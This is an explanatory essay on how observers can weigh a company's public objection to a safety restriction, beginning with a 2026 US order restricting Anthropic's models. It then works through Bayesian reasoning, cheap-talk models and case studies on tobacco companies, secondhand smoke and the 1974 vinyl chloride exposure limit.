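# When a developer publicly disputes a safety restriction, how observers can judge who is right

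## What is in dispute when a company objects to a safety restriction

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the order rested on a narrow, minor flaw that did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

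Long before AI, developers (the companies that make a product) publicly objected when an authority imposed or proposed a safety restriction such as a ban, limit, warning or recall. Observers must decide whether such an objection reflects sound technical judgment or commercial interest, usually without the training or data to check. In the Fable 5 case, the government did not publish its order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so outsiders could not read its reasoning. Instead, they had two incompatible accounts. A source familiar with the government's calls told Fox Business, for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had brushed off the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic said that nobody had given the company any details and that it had never refused to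 fix anything.

### Four questions inside one objection

Asking who is right in such a dispute is too coarse, because one objection usually contains answers to four different questions:

- How large is the hazard if nobody restricts the product?
- How much of that hazard does the restriction remove?
- What does the restriction cost the company, its customers and anyone else who loses the product's benefits?
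- Was the procedure fair? Did the authority give reasons, hear the company and stay within the law?

Anthropic answered all four in about a page. On the hazard, it said the flaw had exposed only a few simple, previously known software vulnerabilities. On the restriction's effect, it said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, which implies that withdrawing Fable 5 would do little to hinder attackers. On the restriction's drawbacks, it said applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry. On procedure, it complained that the letter it received lacked specifics and was sent outside the transparent statutory process it says it favors.

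A restriction is worth having when H × r is greater than C, where H is the expected harm without the restriction, r is the share of that harm it removes, and C is its cost in the same units. A company can be badly wrong about H but right about r. Suppose a product causes 100 deaths a year and its maker admits to 20. If a ban would send nearly all users to a substitute that is just as dangerous, it might prevent only five deaths, and the maker would be right to say it would achieve little. Whether the authority followed proper procedure is a separate question. An authority can reach the right answer by a bad process, and a company that wins in court on procedure hasn't shown that its product is safe.

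One case from medicine is mixed in this way. In 1999 a patient died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a weakened adenovirus to carry the gene. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the trial, the university's other gene-therapy studies, similar studies elsewhere and two cancer experiments that a drug company was running with adenovirus. Henry Miller, a former FDA reviewer who became a critic of the agency, called the response disproportionate in an article for the Hoover Institution. The hazard was plainly real, since someone had died, but the restriction could still have been too broad. While nobody knew the cause, there was some logic in pausing other trials that used the same virus, and much less in halting experiments that did not involve it.

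### What a commercial motive does to a company's word

A developer facing a restriction stands to lose money, which is a good reason to give its word less weight. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes the common-sense rule that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's credibility suffers badly. Sincerity only partly removes this concern, because interests also bias the opinions of people who believe what they say. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

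A company's motive doesn't weaken an argument whose premises other people can test. Anthropic asserted, for example, that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anyone with the demonstration and access to those models could check this, and the result would not depend on Anthropic's honesty. The company's motive is a reason to run the test, but not a reason to conclude that the test would fail. Motive can still affect which evidence a company presents. A company can say only true things and leave out a study that went badly, so observers have reason to discount its argument somewhat for what they cannot see.

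The likelihood ratio gives the size of the discount. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and an observer uses it like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The weight of a company's statement depends on how differently the company would have behaved had the claim been false. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that some hazard is negligible, and the company then announces that it is negligible. If companies in that position say so 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the observer should multiply the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability to 21%. Suppose instead that the company publishes a test that any rival laboratory could repeat, and that companies do this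 60% of the time when the hazard is negligible and 10% of the time when it isn't. The observer should then multiply the original odds by 6, which raises the probability to 60%.

The cancer-drug figures allow a rough calculation with real numbers. Assume that half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavorable verdict. Company-funded studies avoided such a verdict 95% of the time, so even if every good drug passed, nine in ten of the bad ones passed too, and a pass can multiply the odds by 1.1 at most. For the nonprofit-funded studies, where 62% avoided an unfavorable verdict, the same arithmetic allows a ratio of up to about 4. (The assumption matters a lot here. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of their better drugs, in which case part of the gap is innocent.)

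### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it just as easily whether it is true or false. A company's unsupported claim that its product is safe is a typical example. Farrell and Rabin show in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such statements can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If a weak applicant would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can learn her ability by asking. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because she would make it either way.

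Most disputes over restrictions fall between these extremes, since a company shares some interests with the public, including avoiding a disaster that would hurt them both. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation with a better-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender can credibly report only a broad range containing the truth, and the reports become less informative as their interests diverge.

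In a simple version of the model, a hazard lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the company wants the regulator to believe that the hazard is 0.1 lower than it is. At most two messages can then be credible, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The regulator assumes the middle of the band it hears, which is 0.35 for the low message and 0.85 for the high one. A company whose product sits at exactly 0.7 wants the regulator to believe 0.6, which is halfway between those estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. Companies with worse products do better with the high message, because 0.35 is too far below what they want the regulator to believe. If the company wants the regulator's belief to differ from the truth by a quarter of the scale or more, no message is credible and the regulator learns nothing.

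Farrell and Rabin observe that real listeners start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Observers can sensibly do the same. A company can go beyond cheap talk by making a claim that others can check, or by sending a costly signal, meaning an act that an insincere company would lose too much by imitating.

### Regulators, rivals and campaigners have motives too

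The FDA has long faced accusations of being both too lenient and too strict. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes critics of the drug industry who thought its money had compromised the agency's oversight, and patient groups and investors who blamed the agency for slowing innovation. These accusations correspond to two kinds of mistake, which Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* defines as approving bad products (a type I error) and rejecting good ones (a type II error).

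Miller complains in the Hoover Institution article that regulators are blamed far more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that turned out to cause temporary paralysis in a small number of people. Such victims are visible, and hearings and headlines follow. Patients who would have benefited from a drug that the agency delayed seldom learn of it. In the early 1980s Miller's team was ready to approve human insulin made by gene splicing after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller allows for exceptions, chiefly AIDS activists, who publicized delays and forced the agency to speed up.

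This is one critic's account, and Miller was arguing for moving drug review out of the agency, so it should be discounted for motive too. The mechanism is still plausible, but fear of blame doesn't always make a regulator strict. Leaver, in *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behavior*, modeled well-meaning officials who keep interest groups quiet to avoid criticism. In an earlier version of the paper, regulated firms publicize decisions that go against them, and officials with careers to protect then favor the firms more often. For evidence, Leaver studied US state commissions that regulate electricity companies, and found more rate reviews and lower household bills where commissioners served longer terms.

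Together, Miller's and Leaver's accounts suggest that a regulator tends to avoid provoking whoever can complain most loudly, which may be injured patients in one field and a power company in another. A developer's public objection is also a loud complaint. It puts pressure on the regulator as well as informing it, so a regulator's retreat does not prove that the company was right.

Companies gain when a restriction falls on a rival, and campaign groups attract money and attention by warning about hazards. The report that prompted the Fable 5 order came from researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also builds its own. Amazon's position might lead an observer to examine the report more closely, but it can't show that the flaw was imaginary.

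### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman's paper is about people in the observer's position: novices who have no opinion on the subject worth relying on. When two apparent experts disagree, a novice must decide which to trust more without first becoming an expert. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people in a position to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024) examines all five in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* and finds each much weaker than it looks.

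Novices have trouble judging a dispute by its arguments because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Still, if one side answers every point and the other does not, that is some sign that the first side knows more. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who lacks debating skill, and a large company can afford to prepare.

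Counting heads seems safer, and here Goldman has a small proof that it often isn't. Let H be the disputed claim and let experts X and Y both endorse it. The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

where P(Y | X and H), for example, is the probability that Y endorses the claim given that X does and that it is true. If Y is a disciple who would follow X whether or not the claim is true, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's endorsement adds nothing. The same holds for any number of disciples. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to endorse the claim when it is true as when it is false. Three independent experts then give a ratio of 8, which takes an observer from 50% to 89%. Three who all repeat the first give a ratio of 2, and the observer should stop at 67%. An industry letter with forty signatures may contain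 one opinion, and so may forty campaign groups citing a single study. Levy adds that scientists properly depend on one another all the time, so it takes real knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from herding.

A novice can rely on degrees, professional posts and other appraisals of experts, but must then decide which appraisers to trust. In long-running disputes, both sides tend to have excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Credentials also cover only a narrow field, so a company's chemist may know a great deal about the hazard but have no special knowledge of what the public would lose under a ban.

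Interests and biases are often the easiest evidence for a novice to find, but each side can accuse the other of having them. Researchers who back a restriction may depend on grants and on their standing among colleagues, and Levy doubts that a novice can judge which side's incentives distort its judgment more. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then even agreement within the field is misleading.

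The last of the five sources is track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best. Anyone can later check some claims that only experts can judge now. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will know, and whoever predicted it correctly will have earned some trust. Such records are often missing or disputed, however. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, which shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads but not that you needed them. Safety restrictions have the same problem. If a regulator bans a product and no disaster follows, the ban may have worked or there may never have been a danger.

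Levy concludes that people use the five sources to extend trust they already have, and that the sources do not help people who are truly at a loss. This is probably close to right for a live dispute between two sophisticated parties, but it applies less to disputes that time has settled. Whether a chemical caused cancer may have been an esoteric question when its makers were fighting a limit on it, but decades later anyone can look up the answer and compare it with what each side said.

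## Tobacco companies and secondhand smoke

On January 4, 1954, 14 American tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Experiments on mice had just widely publicized the theory that smoking causes lung cancer. The advertisement appeared in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million Americans, according to court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*.

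In a text that PBS has published, the companies promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to set up a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to manage it. They also promised to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge, advised by scientists with no stake in the industry. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the companies' chief executives had met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan their response to the cancer research, and the firm then ran the committee from one floor below its own offices.

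None of the three promises named a result that would lead the companies to accept that smoking was dangerous. In 1954 this omission wasn't damning. Even Kessler (2006), in the federal ruling against the companies, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, dated the scientific consensus on smoking and disease to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. A company could honestly ask for more research before then, but these companies kept asking afterward. Scientists at R.J. Reynolds called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established", and 28 years later a Reynolds press release still described the link between smoking and disease as "an open controversy".

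This strategy is usually called manufactured doubt. The company only has to keep the question of safety open, not persuade anyone that its product is safe, because uncertainty leads smokers to put off quitting and legislators to put off acting. Calling for more research suits this purpose because more research is nearly always worth doing. The company can truthfully say so whether its product is harmless or deadly, so the statement is not evidence of either.

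### From smokers to bystanders

In the 1980s the companies faced a second dispute, about secondhand smoke (also called passive smoking or environmental tobacco smoke). The science was harder this time because bystanders inhale far less smoke than smokers do, so any effect is small. Almost everyone has also had some exposure, so researchers had no completely unexposed group for comparison. Most studies compared nonsmoking women whose husbands smoked with nonsmoking women whose husbands didn't. They reported a relative risk, where 1.0 means the two groups had the same rate of lung cancer and 1.2 means the rate was 20% higher among the smokers' wives.

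Honest researchers could be unsure whether secondhand smoke caused lung cancer. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), an epidemiologist recalls a study that even asked people whether their spouse smoked in the bedroom. The data showed no clear link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. The researchers drew no conclusion because they had few cases and expected any effect to be small.

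The British industry treated a similar result very differently. In June 1986 The Times of London reported "no significant danger" from passive smoking, based on a study that it said involved over 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the relevant data covered only 47 married nonsmokers with lung cancer. The relative risk was about 1.1, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 2.4, so the study could neither show an effect nor rule out a large one. Within three days, the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was exploiting the article. The study's own team, which included the statistician P.N. Lee, had also pooled all the published studies and found an increase in risk of about 30%, within the 20% to 50% that Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, thought likely.

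### The EPA's 90% confidence interval

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a draft assessment for public comment in 1990 and published the final version, *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992), in January 1993. It classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. The agency had combined the results of 30 studies, 11 of them American, from eight countries.

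The companies' best objection concerned a confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers conventionally use a 95% interval and call an increased risk statistically significant if the whole interval lies above 1.0. If there is no effect, chance will produce a false finding of harm about one time in 40. A 90% interval is narrower, so it is more likely to lie entirely above 1.0, and the rate of false findings doubles to one in 20.

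The EPA used 95% confidence intervals in its 1990 draft and 90% intervals later, according to Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* (2012), a lawyer's critique of the agency. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist who was advising the EPA on the draft, objected that a change at that stage looked like an attempt to influence the outcome. His objection was reasonable because when analysts choose a standard after seeing the data, an outsider can't tell whether they chose it on principle or to get the answer they wanted. Many scientists independent of the tobacco industry made the same objection at the time, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*.

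In *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), the EPA replied that it had used a one-tailed test, which tests for harm but not for protection, in both drafts and the final report. A 90% interval normally goes with such a test, so the agency may have changed its intervals to match a test it was already using. The EPA justified the one-tailed test by arguing that because smoking causes lung cancer in smokers, weaker doses of chemically similar smoke might have no effect but were unlikely to prevent the disease. That argument settles the direction of any effect without assuming that there is one. David Burns, who had worked on the assessment, later gave a less careful defense. He testified that the advisers chose the test because they had already decided that secondhand smoke was a carcinogen, which comes much closer to assuming the harm that the test was meant to detect.

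The choice between a 90% and a 95% confidence interval can't alone establish Schachtman Law's claim that the EPA's normal methods would have produced no statistically significant association. For the American studies, the EPA's combined relative risk was 1.19, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.35. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate (measured on a logarithmic scale), and a 95% interval extends 1.96, so widening the EPA's interval to 95% gives roughly 1.01 to 1.38, which still narrowly excludes 1.0. Fontham (1994), a large study of secondhand smoke and lung cancer, labels the original range a 95% interval. If that label is right, the objection that the EPA used a 90% interval is mistaken.

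So the critics also relied on their complaint about which studies the EPA had counted. They pointed to a large study of Missouri women, led by Brownson, that found no overall increase in risk. The EPA answered that this study and three others came out after its cutoff date, and that all four supported its conclusion. One of them, a study of Florida women, found a 60% increase. Even Brownson's team found significantly more lung cancer among the women with the heaviest exposure. Adding the Missouri study but not the Florida one would also have been cherry-picking.

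Some of the evidence did not depend on the interval. In 24 of the 30 studies, smokers' wives had the higher risk. If secondhand smoke had no effect and each study were equally likely to err in either direction, 24 or more studies would show a higher risk about seven times in 10,000. All 17 studies that reported risk by level of exposure found more lung cancer in the most exposed group, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 times. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the studies could still share a bias. The industry suggested, for example, that smokers' wives shared their husbands' bad diets. The EPA countered with Japanese studies, which found the same pattern in a country where people ate little fat.

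Fontham's study then addressed both problems. It was the largest of its kind so far, it allowed for diet and other likely explanations, and it found significantly higher risks from exposure at home, at work and in social settings. Its data were only partly new, because the EPA had already used results from the study's first three years, which carried more weight in the agency's combined estimate than any other American study. The later cases could have weakened the link, but the finished study supported the EPA's conclusion. In 2003, the BMJ editorial *Effect of passive smoking on health* still described the impact of secondhand smoke as contested. In *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (2015), Cao, Yang and colleagues reviewed 16 meta-analyses covering 25 health problems. They found significantly raised risks for 11 and no significant association for eight.

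### The industry wins in court, then loses on jurisdiction

The tobacco companies sued the EPA in 1993, and five years later Judge William Osteen of the federal district court in North Carolina ruled for them. He called the agency's defense of the one-tailed test circular. He also found that the EPA had "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun" (Environment News, *Federal Court Rejects EPA Secondhand Smoke Study*, 1998) and had left the industry off an advisory panel that the law required to include it. The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, had unanimously endorsed the final conclusions, but that did not meet the legal requirement for industry representation.

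In 2002 a federal appeals court threw out Osteen's decision. It held that he had no jurisdiction to review the EPA's report because the report was not a "final agency action", the kind of decision that companies can challenge in court. The appeals court did not discuss the science. Judge Widener, who wrote the opinion, voted against his apparent interests, since he was a lifelong smoker who grew tobacco on his farm.

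An observer who took these rulings to settle whether secondhand smoke causes cancer would have changed sides twice for poor reasons. Osteen's criticisms of the EPA's procedure may well have been fair, but they bore on how far to trust the agency and only indirectly on whether the smoke caused cancer. The 2002 reversal had no bearing on that question.

### What an industry-affiliated "not harmful" was worth

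Most observers never read the underlying studies and rely on review articles, in which an expert summarizes the research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) tested whether a review's conclusion was associated with its quality, its authors' affiliations or other features. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995.

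BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that the odds of concluding that passive smoking is not harmful were 88 times as high for authors with tobacco industry ties as for other authors. This is a ratio of odds, not percentages. For instance, if 10% of unaffiliated authors found no harm, their odds of doing so would be 1 to 9. The affiliated authors' odds would then be 88 to 9, or about 91%.

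This is enough to put an upper limit on how far an affiliated author's "not harmful" verdict should have moved an observer. Secondhand smoke turned out to be harmful, so the share of affiliated authors' verdicts that were "not harmful" estimates how often they reach that verdict when it is false. They could reach it at most 100% of the time if it were true, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by that share. The table shows the resulting upper limits under three assumptions about the unaffiliated authors, for an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that secondhand smoke is harmful.

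| Assumed share of unaffiliated authors finding no harm | Implied share of affiliated authors finding no harm | Highest likelihood ratio, affiliated author | Observer's belief in "not harmful" afterward | Same belief after an unaffiliated author's "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 1.22 | 55% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 1.10 | 52% | 91% |
| 20% | 96% | 1.05 | 51% | 83% |

So an affiliated author's reassurance should have shifted the observer's estimate by at most five percentage points, and probably less. The same reassurance from an unaffiliated author could have shifted it a great deal. Reading many affiliated reviews would not have helped much. Thirty reviews with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 17, but only if the authors reached their views independently, and authors working for one industry are much like the disciples in Goldman's proof.

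The tobacco industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the hazard and paid them to write, rather than corrupting anyone. The same possibility complicates judgments about funding bias in drug research. It makes little difference to the observer, because an industry with enough money can find a few sincere doubters whether or not its product is dangerous. Their publications are therefore weak evidence about the danger.

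Observers could discount reviews by industry-affiliated authors only if they knew who was affiliated, and three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding. Lee's 1992 book, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, argued that there was no hazard but didn't mention that he was a consultant to the tobacco industry, as Law (1993) complained in a review. Goldman treats an expert's interests as evidence that a novice can use, but many novices here had no way to learn what those interests were.

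### What the companies knew

In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette makers for fraud under a racketeering law. To win, it had to prove that the companies knew their public statements were false. Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that they did, about both smoking and secondhand smoke, and the D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, upheld her main findings.

The appeals court picked out three examples on secondhand smoke:

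- In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper reporting that secondhand smoke damaged nonsmokers' airways. He found "little to criticize" and called it excellent work that "could be very damaging" to the industry.
- In 1982 a research facility sponsored by Philip Morris concluded that the smoke from a cigarette's burning end, which makes up most secondhand smoke, is more irritating or toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale.
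- The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, publicly claimed that a 1981 study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer contained a statistical error. Kessler found that the institute knew there was no such error and that the study was correct.

Internal statements like these are much stronger evidence than public ones. A tobacco company benefits from publicly disputing a damaging paper whether or not the paper is sound, but a company scientist gains nothing by telling his employer that the paper is excellent unless it is. Suppose company scientists would write such a memo 10% of the time if the paper were sound and 1% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so one memo would raise an observer's confidence that the paper is sound from 50% to 91%.

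*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, disputed Kessler's reading in *Appeals Court Says Cigarette Makers Are Racketeers*, arguing that none of the three examples shows executives privately conceding that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer or heart disease. This is right about the first two, which concern damaged airways and toxic smoke, not cancer. The objection is weaker against the third, in which the institute attacked a lung cancer study for an error it knew did not exist. The D.C. Circuit's review was also lenient, since it had to accept Kessler's findings unless they were clearly wrong, but the companies did not dispute the accuracy of those findings on appeal. They argued instead that scientists had reached no consensus before 1986 and that some still had doubts afterward. The court replied that this was irrelevant, because a speaker who knows a statement is false commits fraud whether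 or not others have realized it is false.

Outsiders could not have used this evidence when they needed it, because the 1980 review was in Philip Morris's files and the public learned of such documents through lawsuits, years or decades later. Even then, the record was incomplete. In 2004 the trial court partly granted a request to punish Philip Morris for destroying evidence, and the Justice Department reports a finding against eleven of the company's executives and officers "at the highest corporate level".

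The companies also hid their part in research that looked independent. *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (Richard Barnes, Glantz and Hammond, 2007) reports that R.J. Reynolds originated and largely controlled the 16 Cities Study, which compared exposure to smoke at home and at work. The study grew out of an industry plan to block a federal workplace standard. It combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not. If half the offices in a sample are smoke-free and the other half have an exposure of 10 units, the average is 5. A company can then quote the low average as a reason not to restrict smoking in the smoky half.

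### What observers could have noticed

By 1998 a federal judge had ruled for the tobacco industry, independent scientists shared its main statistical complaint, and the EPA had changed its confidence intervals partway through its assessment. These were good reasons to think the EPA had handled the assessment badly, but not to conclude that secondhand smoke was harmless.

Other public evidence correctly suggested that the industry was wrong. By the 1990s it had been calling for more research for almost 40 years without saying what finding would settle the matter. A company can name such a finding, as DuPont did in the 1970s when it promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed a danger to health. In the British episode, anyone with access to a medical library in 1986 could have compared the council's use of the Times story with the study itself, and found that the study included 47 patients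 and gave a pooled estimate of 30% more lung cancer.

The EPA had found that secondhand smoke caused bronchitis or pneumonia in 150,000 to 300,000 American children under 18 months old every year. The industry's advertising campaign of the 1990s attacked the lung cancer figures but, by the EPA's account, neither accepted nor disputed the findings on children. An observer could have accepted every complaint about the 90% confidence interval and still concluded from those findings that secondhand smoke was harmful.

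## Vinyl chloride makers and the 1974 exposure limit

The American makers of vinyl chloride conceded in 1974, within months of the first reported deaths, that the chemical caused cancer, whereas the tobacco companies disputed the hazard of their product for decades. The vinyl chloride makers fought the government's workplace limit mainly by arguing that no plant could meet it and that trying would ruin the industry. By 1976 outsiders could compare those predictions with what had happened.

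Vinyl chloride is the gas that chemical companies use to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In 1974 about 1,500 Americans worked in the largely automated plants that made the gas, and about 5,000 in the plants that turned it into PVC. PVC reactors needed frequent cleaning, and at many companies a worker climbed inside to chip residue off the walls. Hundreds of thousands of other people shaped the finished plastic, which gave off a little trapped vinyl chloride when heated. The legal exposure limit of 500 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm) dated from a time when the main worry was fire.

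### Three deaths in Louisville

Between September 1971 and December 1973, three people who had worked at B.F. Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, died of angiosarcoma of the liver. The plant's physician, J.L. Creech, recognized how unusual this was. No more than 20 to 30 people a year get the disease, according to the appeals court ruling that later upheld the new limit (Clark, 1975, *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*). If that figure is for the United States, you would expect one case in a group of 1,000 people roughly every 8,000 years. Federal health officials heard about the deaths in January 1974, and by the summer they knew of 13 cases among vinyl chloride workers.

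Clark traced the warnings to 1949, when Soviet researchers found liver damage in 15 of 45 workers. In the late 1950s, Dow Chemical found liver irregularities in animals exposed to 100 ppm. It recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961 and sharply cut its own workers' exposure, but the industry as a whole kept to 500 ppm. In 1970 an Italian researcher, P.L. Viola, reported cancers in rats that had breathed 30,000 ppm. The companies had some excuse for waiting, because this was 60 times the legal limit and Viola cautioned against drawing conclusions about people.

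The manufacturers had much less excuse after January 1973, by which time Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, had found liver and kidney tumors in rats exposed to 250 ppm, half the legal American limit. American manufacturers knew of the results but kept them secret under a confidentiality agreement with the European companies that had paid for the work. That month the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, publicly asked for information on vinyl chloride's hazards. NIOSH's director, Marcus Key, recalled in a June 1974 letter to *Chemical & Engineering News* that the Manufacturing Chemists Association, an industry body, sent its recommended warning label and mentioned no effects on animals or workers.

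Clark wrote that the companies told NIOSH about the European findings at a meeting in July 1973. Key, who attended, remembered hearing of several tumors in an unfinished study, but nothing about Maltoni or liver cancer. Key had his agency's reputation to protect, but on either account the companies withheld the findings for at least six months.

### The limit falls from 500 to 1

In April 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, set an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Days later, an experiment sponsored by the chemists' association found the same liver cancer in two of 200 mice exposed to 50 ppm. This time the association promptly told the government. In May OSHA proposed a limit of "no detectable level", using measurements sensitive to about 1 ppm.

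The final rule, OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), came out in October and was somewhat looser. It allowed an average of up to 1 ppm over eight hours, with 15-minute peaks of up to 5 ppm. Companies had to meet these limits through engineering and better work practices as far as feasible, and give workers respirators where those weren't enough.

Some companies still doubted that low exposures were dangerous. Dow had followed 335 workers over seven years and found no cancer among those exposed to less than 200 ppm. OSHA replied that the group was too small and left out many of the people with the longest exposure. Simple arithmetic supports the point about size. If exposure had given one worker in 1,000 cancer during those years, a group of 335 would still have had about a 72% chance of showing no cases.

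### Which rule the predictions were about

Most of the alarming figures date from the summer of 1974 and refer to the stricter May proposal. The largest, a loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion a year in production, came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that the Society of the Plastics Industry had hired. The trade article *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* explained that Little had calculated the effects of immediately shutting every PVC resin plant in the country. The figures may have been fair estimates of the effects of a shutdown, but they were not evidence that the proposal would cause one. *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reported that a union leader called the job figures "blackmail".

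Two manufacturers made more direct predictions about the May proposal. A vice president of Tenneco called it "unrealistic and impossible" and said that even reaching five times the proposed level would take two to three years and at least $10 million. Hooker Chemical said it could not run its plants at "no detectable level" and predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the *Quote* page on the Cry Wolf Project's website, which collects industry warnings of this kind.

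Other predictions also applied to the final rule. The same project quotes a working group of the chemists' association as saying in March, before OSHA had proposed a permanent limit, that any limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". After the final rule came out, Firestone Plastics Company and Union Carbide told the court in their joint *Brief for Petitioners-Intervenor* that levels below 10 ppm were not technically feasible and that getting average exposure below 25 ppm would take several years.

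The $1 billion estimate usually compared with the actual cost came from OSHA's consultant, Foster D. Snell. Snell finished in September, before the final rule existed, and the strictest level it studied was 0 to 1 ppm. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise from 7.41 cents a pound to 7.69 cents if makers of the gas reached an average of 2 to 5 ppm, but to 12.71 cents at "no detectable level". About 95% of the increase therefore came from tightening the limit beyond 2 to 5 ppm. The final rule fell somewhere between those two levels, and Snell might well have estimated a lower cost for it than for the May proposal.

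### Compliance in 18 months

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared the forecasts with the results in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). Makers of vinyl chloride and PVC had fully complied within 18 months, by about April 1976, without the shutdown assumed in the forecast of 2.2 million lost jobs. They spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of Snell's estimate. Their costs rose and their production capacity shrank only modestly, and there was little sign that they had trouble supplying customers.

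Companies met the limit mostly by methods that OSHA had foreseen. They stopped leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated more of the work. Nobody had predicted a new "stripping" process that went on sale within a year and made PVC resin more efficiently while reducing exposure. New production methods also largely did away with cleaning reactors by hand, and the companies that developed them earned licensing fees. The limit was still demanding, and NIOSH, which later surveyed plastics plants, noted that it had required state-of-the-art controls.

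Companies could be in "full compliance" without the air at every workstation falling to 1 ppm, because the rule let them use respirators where engineering controls fell short. OSHA itself had predicted only that plants would eventually reach 1 ppm for most jobs most of the time. The industry's much stronger claim turned out to be wrong.

### What the public record already held in 1974

Observers had some grounds for doubting the industry before the results came in. The warning about limits below 50 ppm already looked weak by July, when Goodrich testified that average exposure in several of its PVC plants had fallen from 35–40 ppm early in the year to 12–13 ppm. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the later claim in Firestone's brief that getting below 25 ppm would take years, although the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a plant's average can hide a few workers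 with much higher exposure. Goodrich's chemical president also presented the industry's counteroffer, an average of no more than 10 ppm by October 1976, when several Goodrich plants were already within 3 ppm of that level. The industry met the 1 ppm limit about six months before the date it had offered for 10 ppm.

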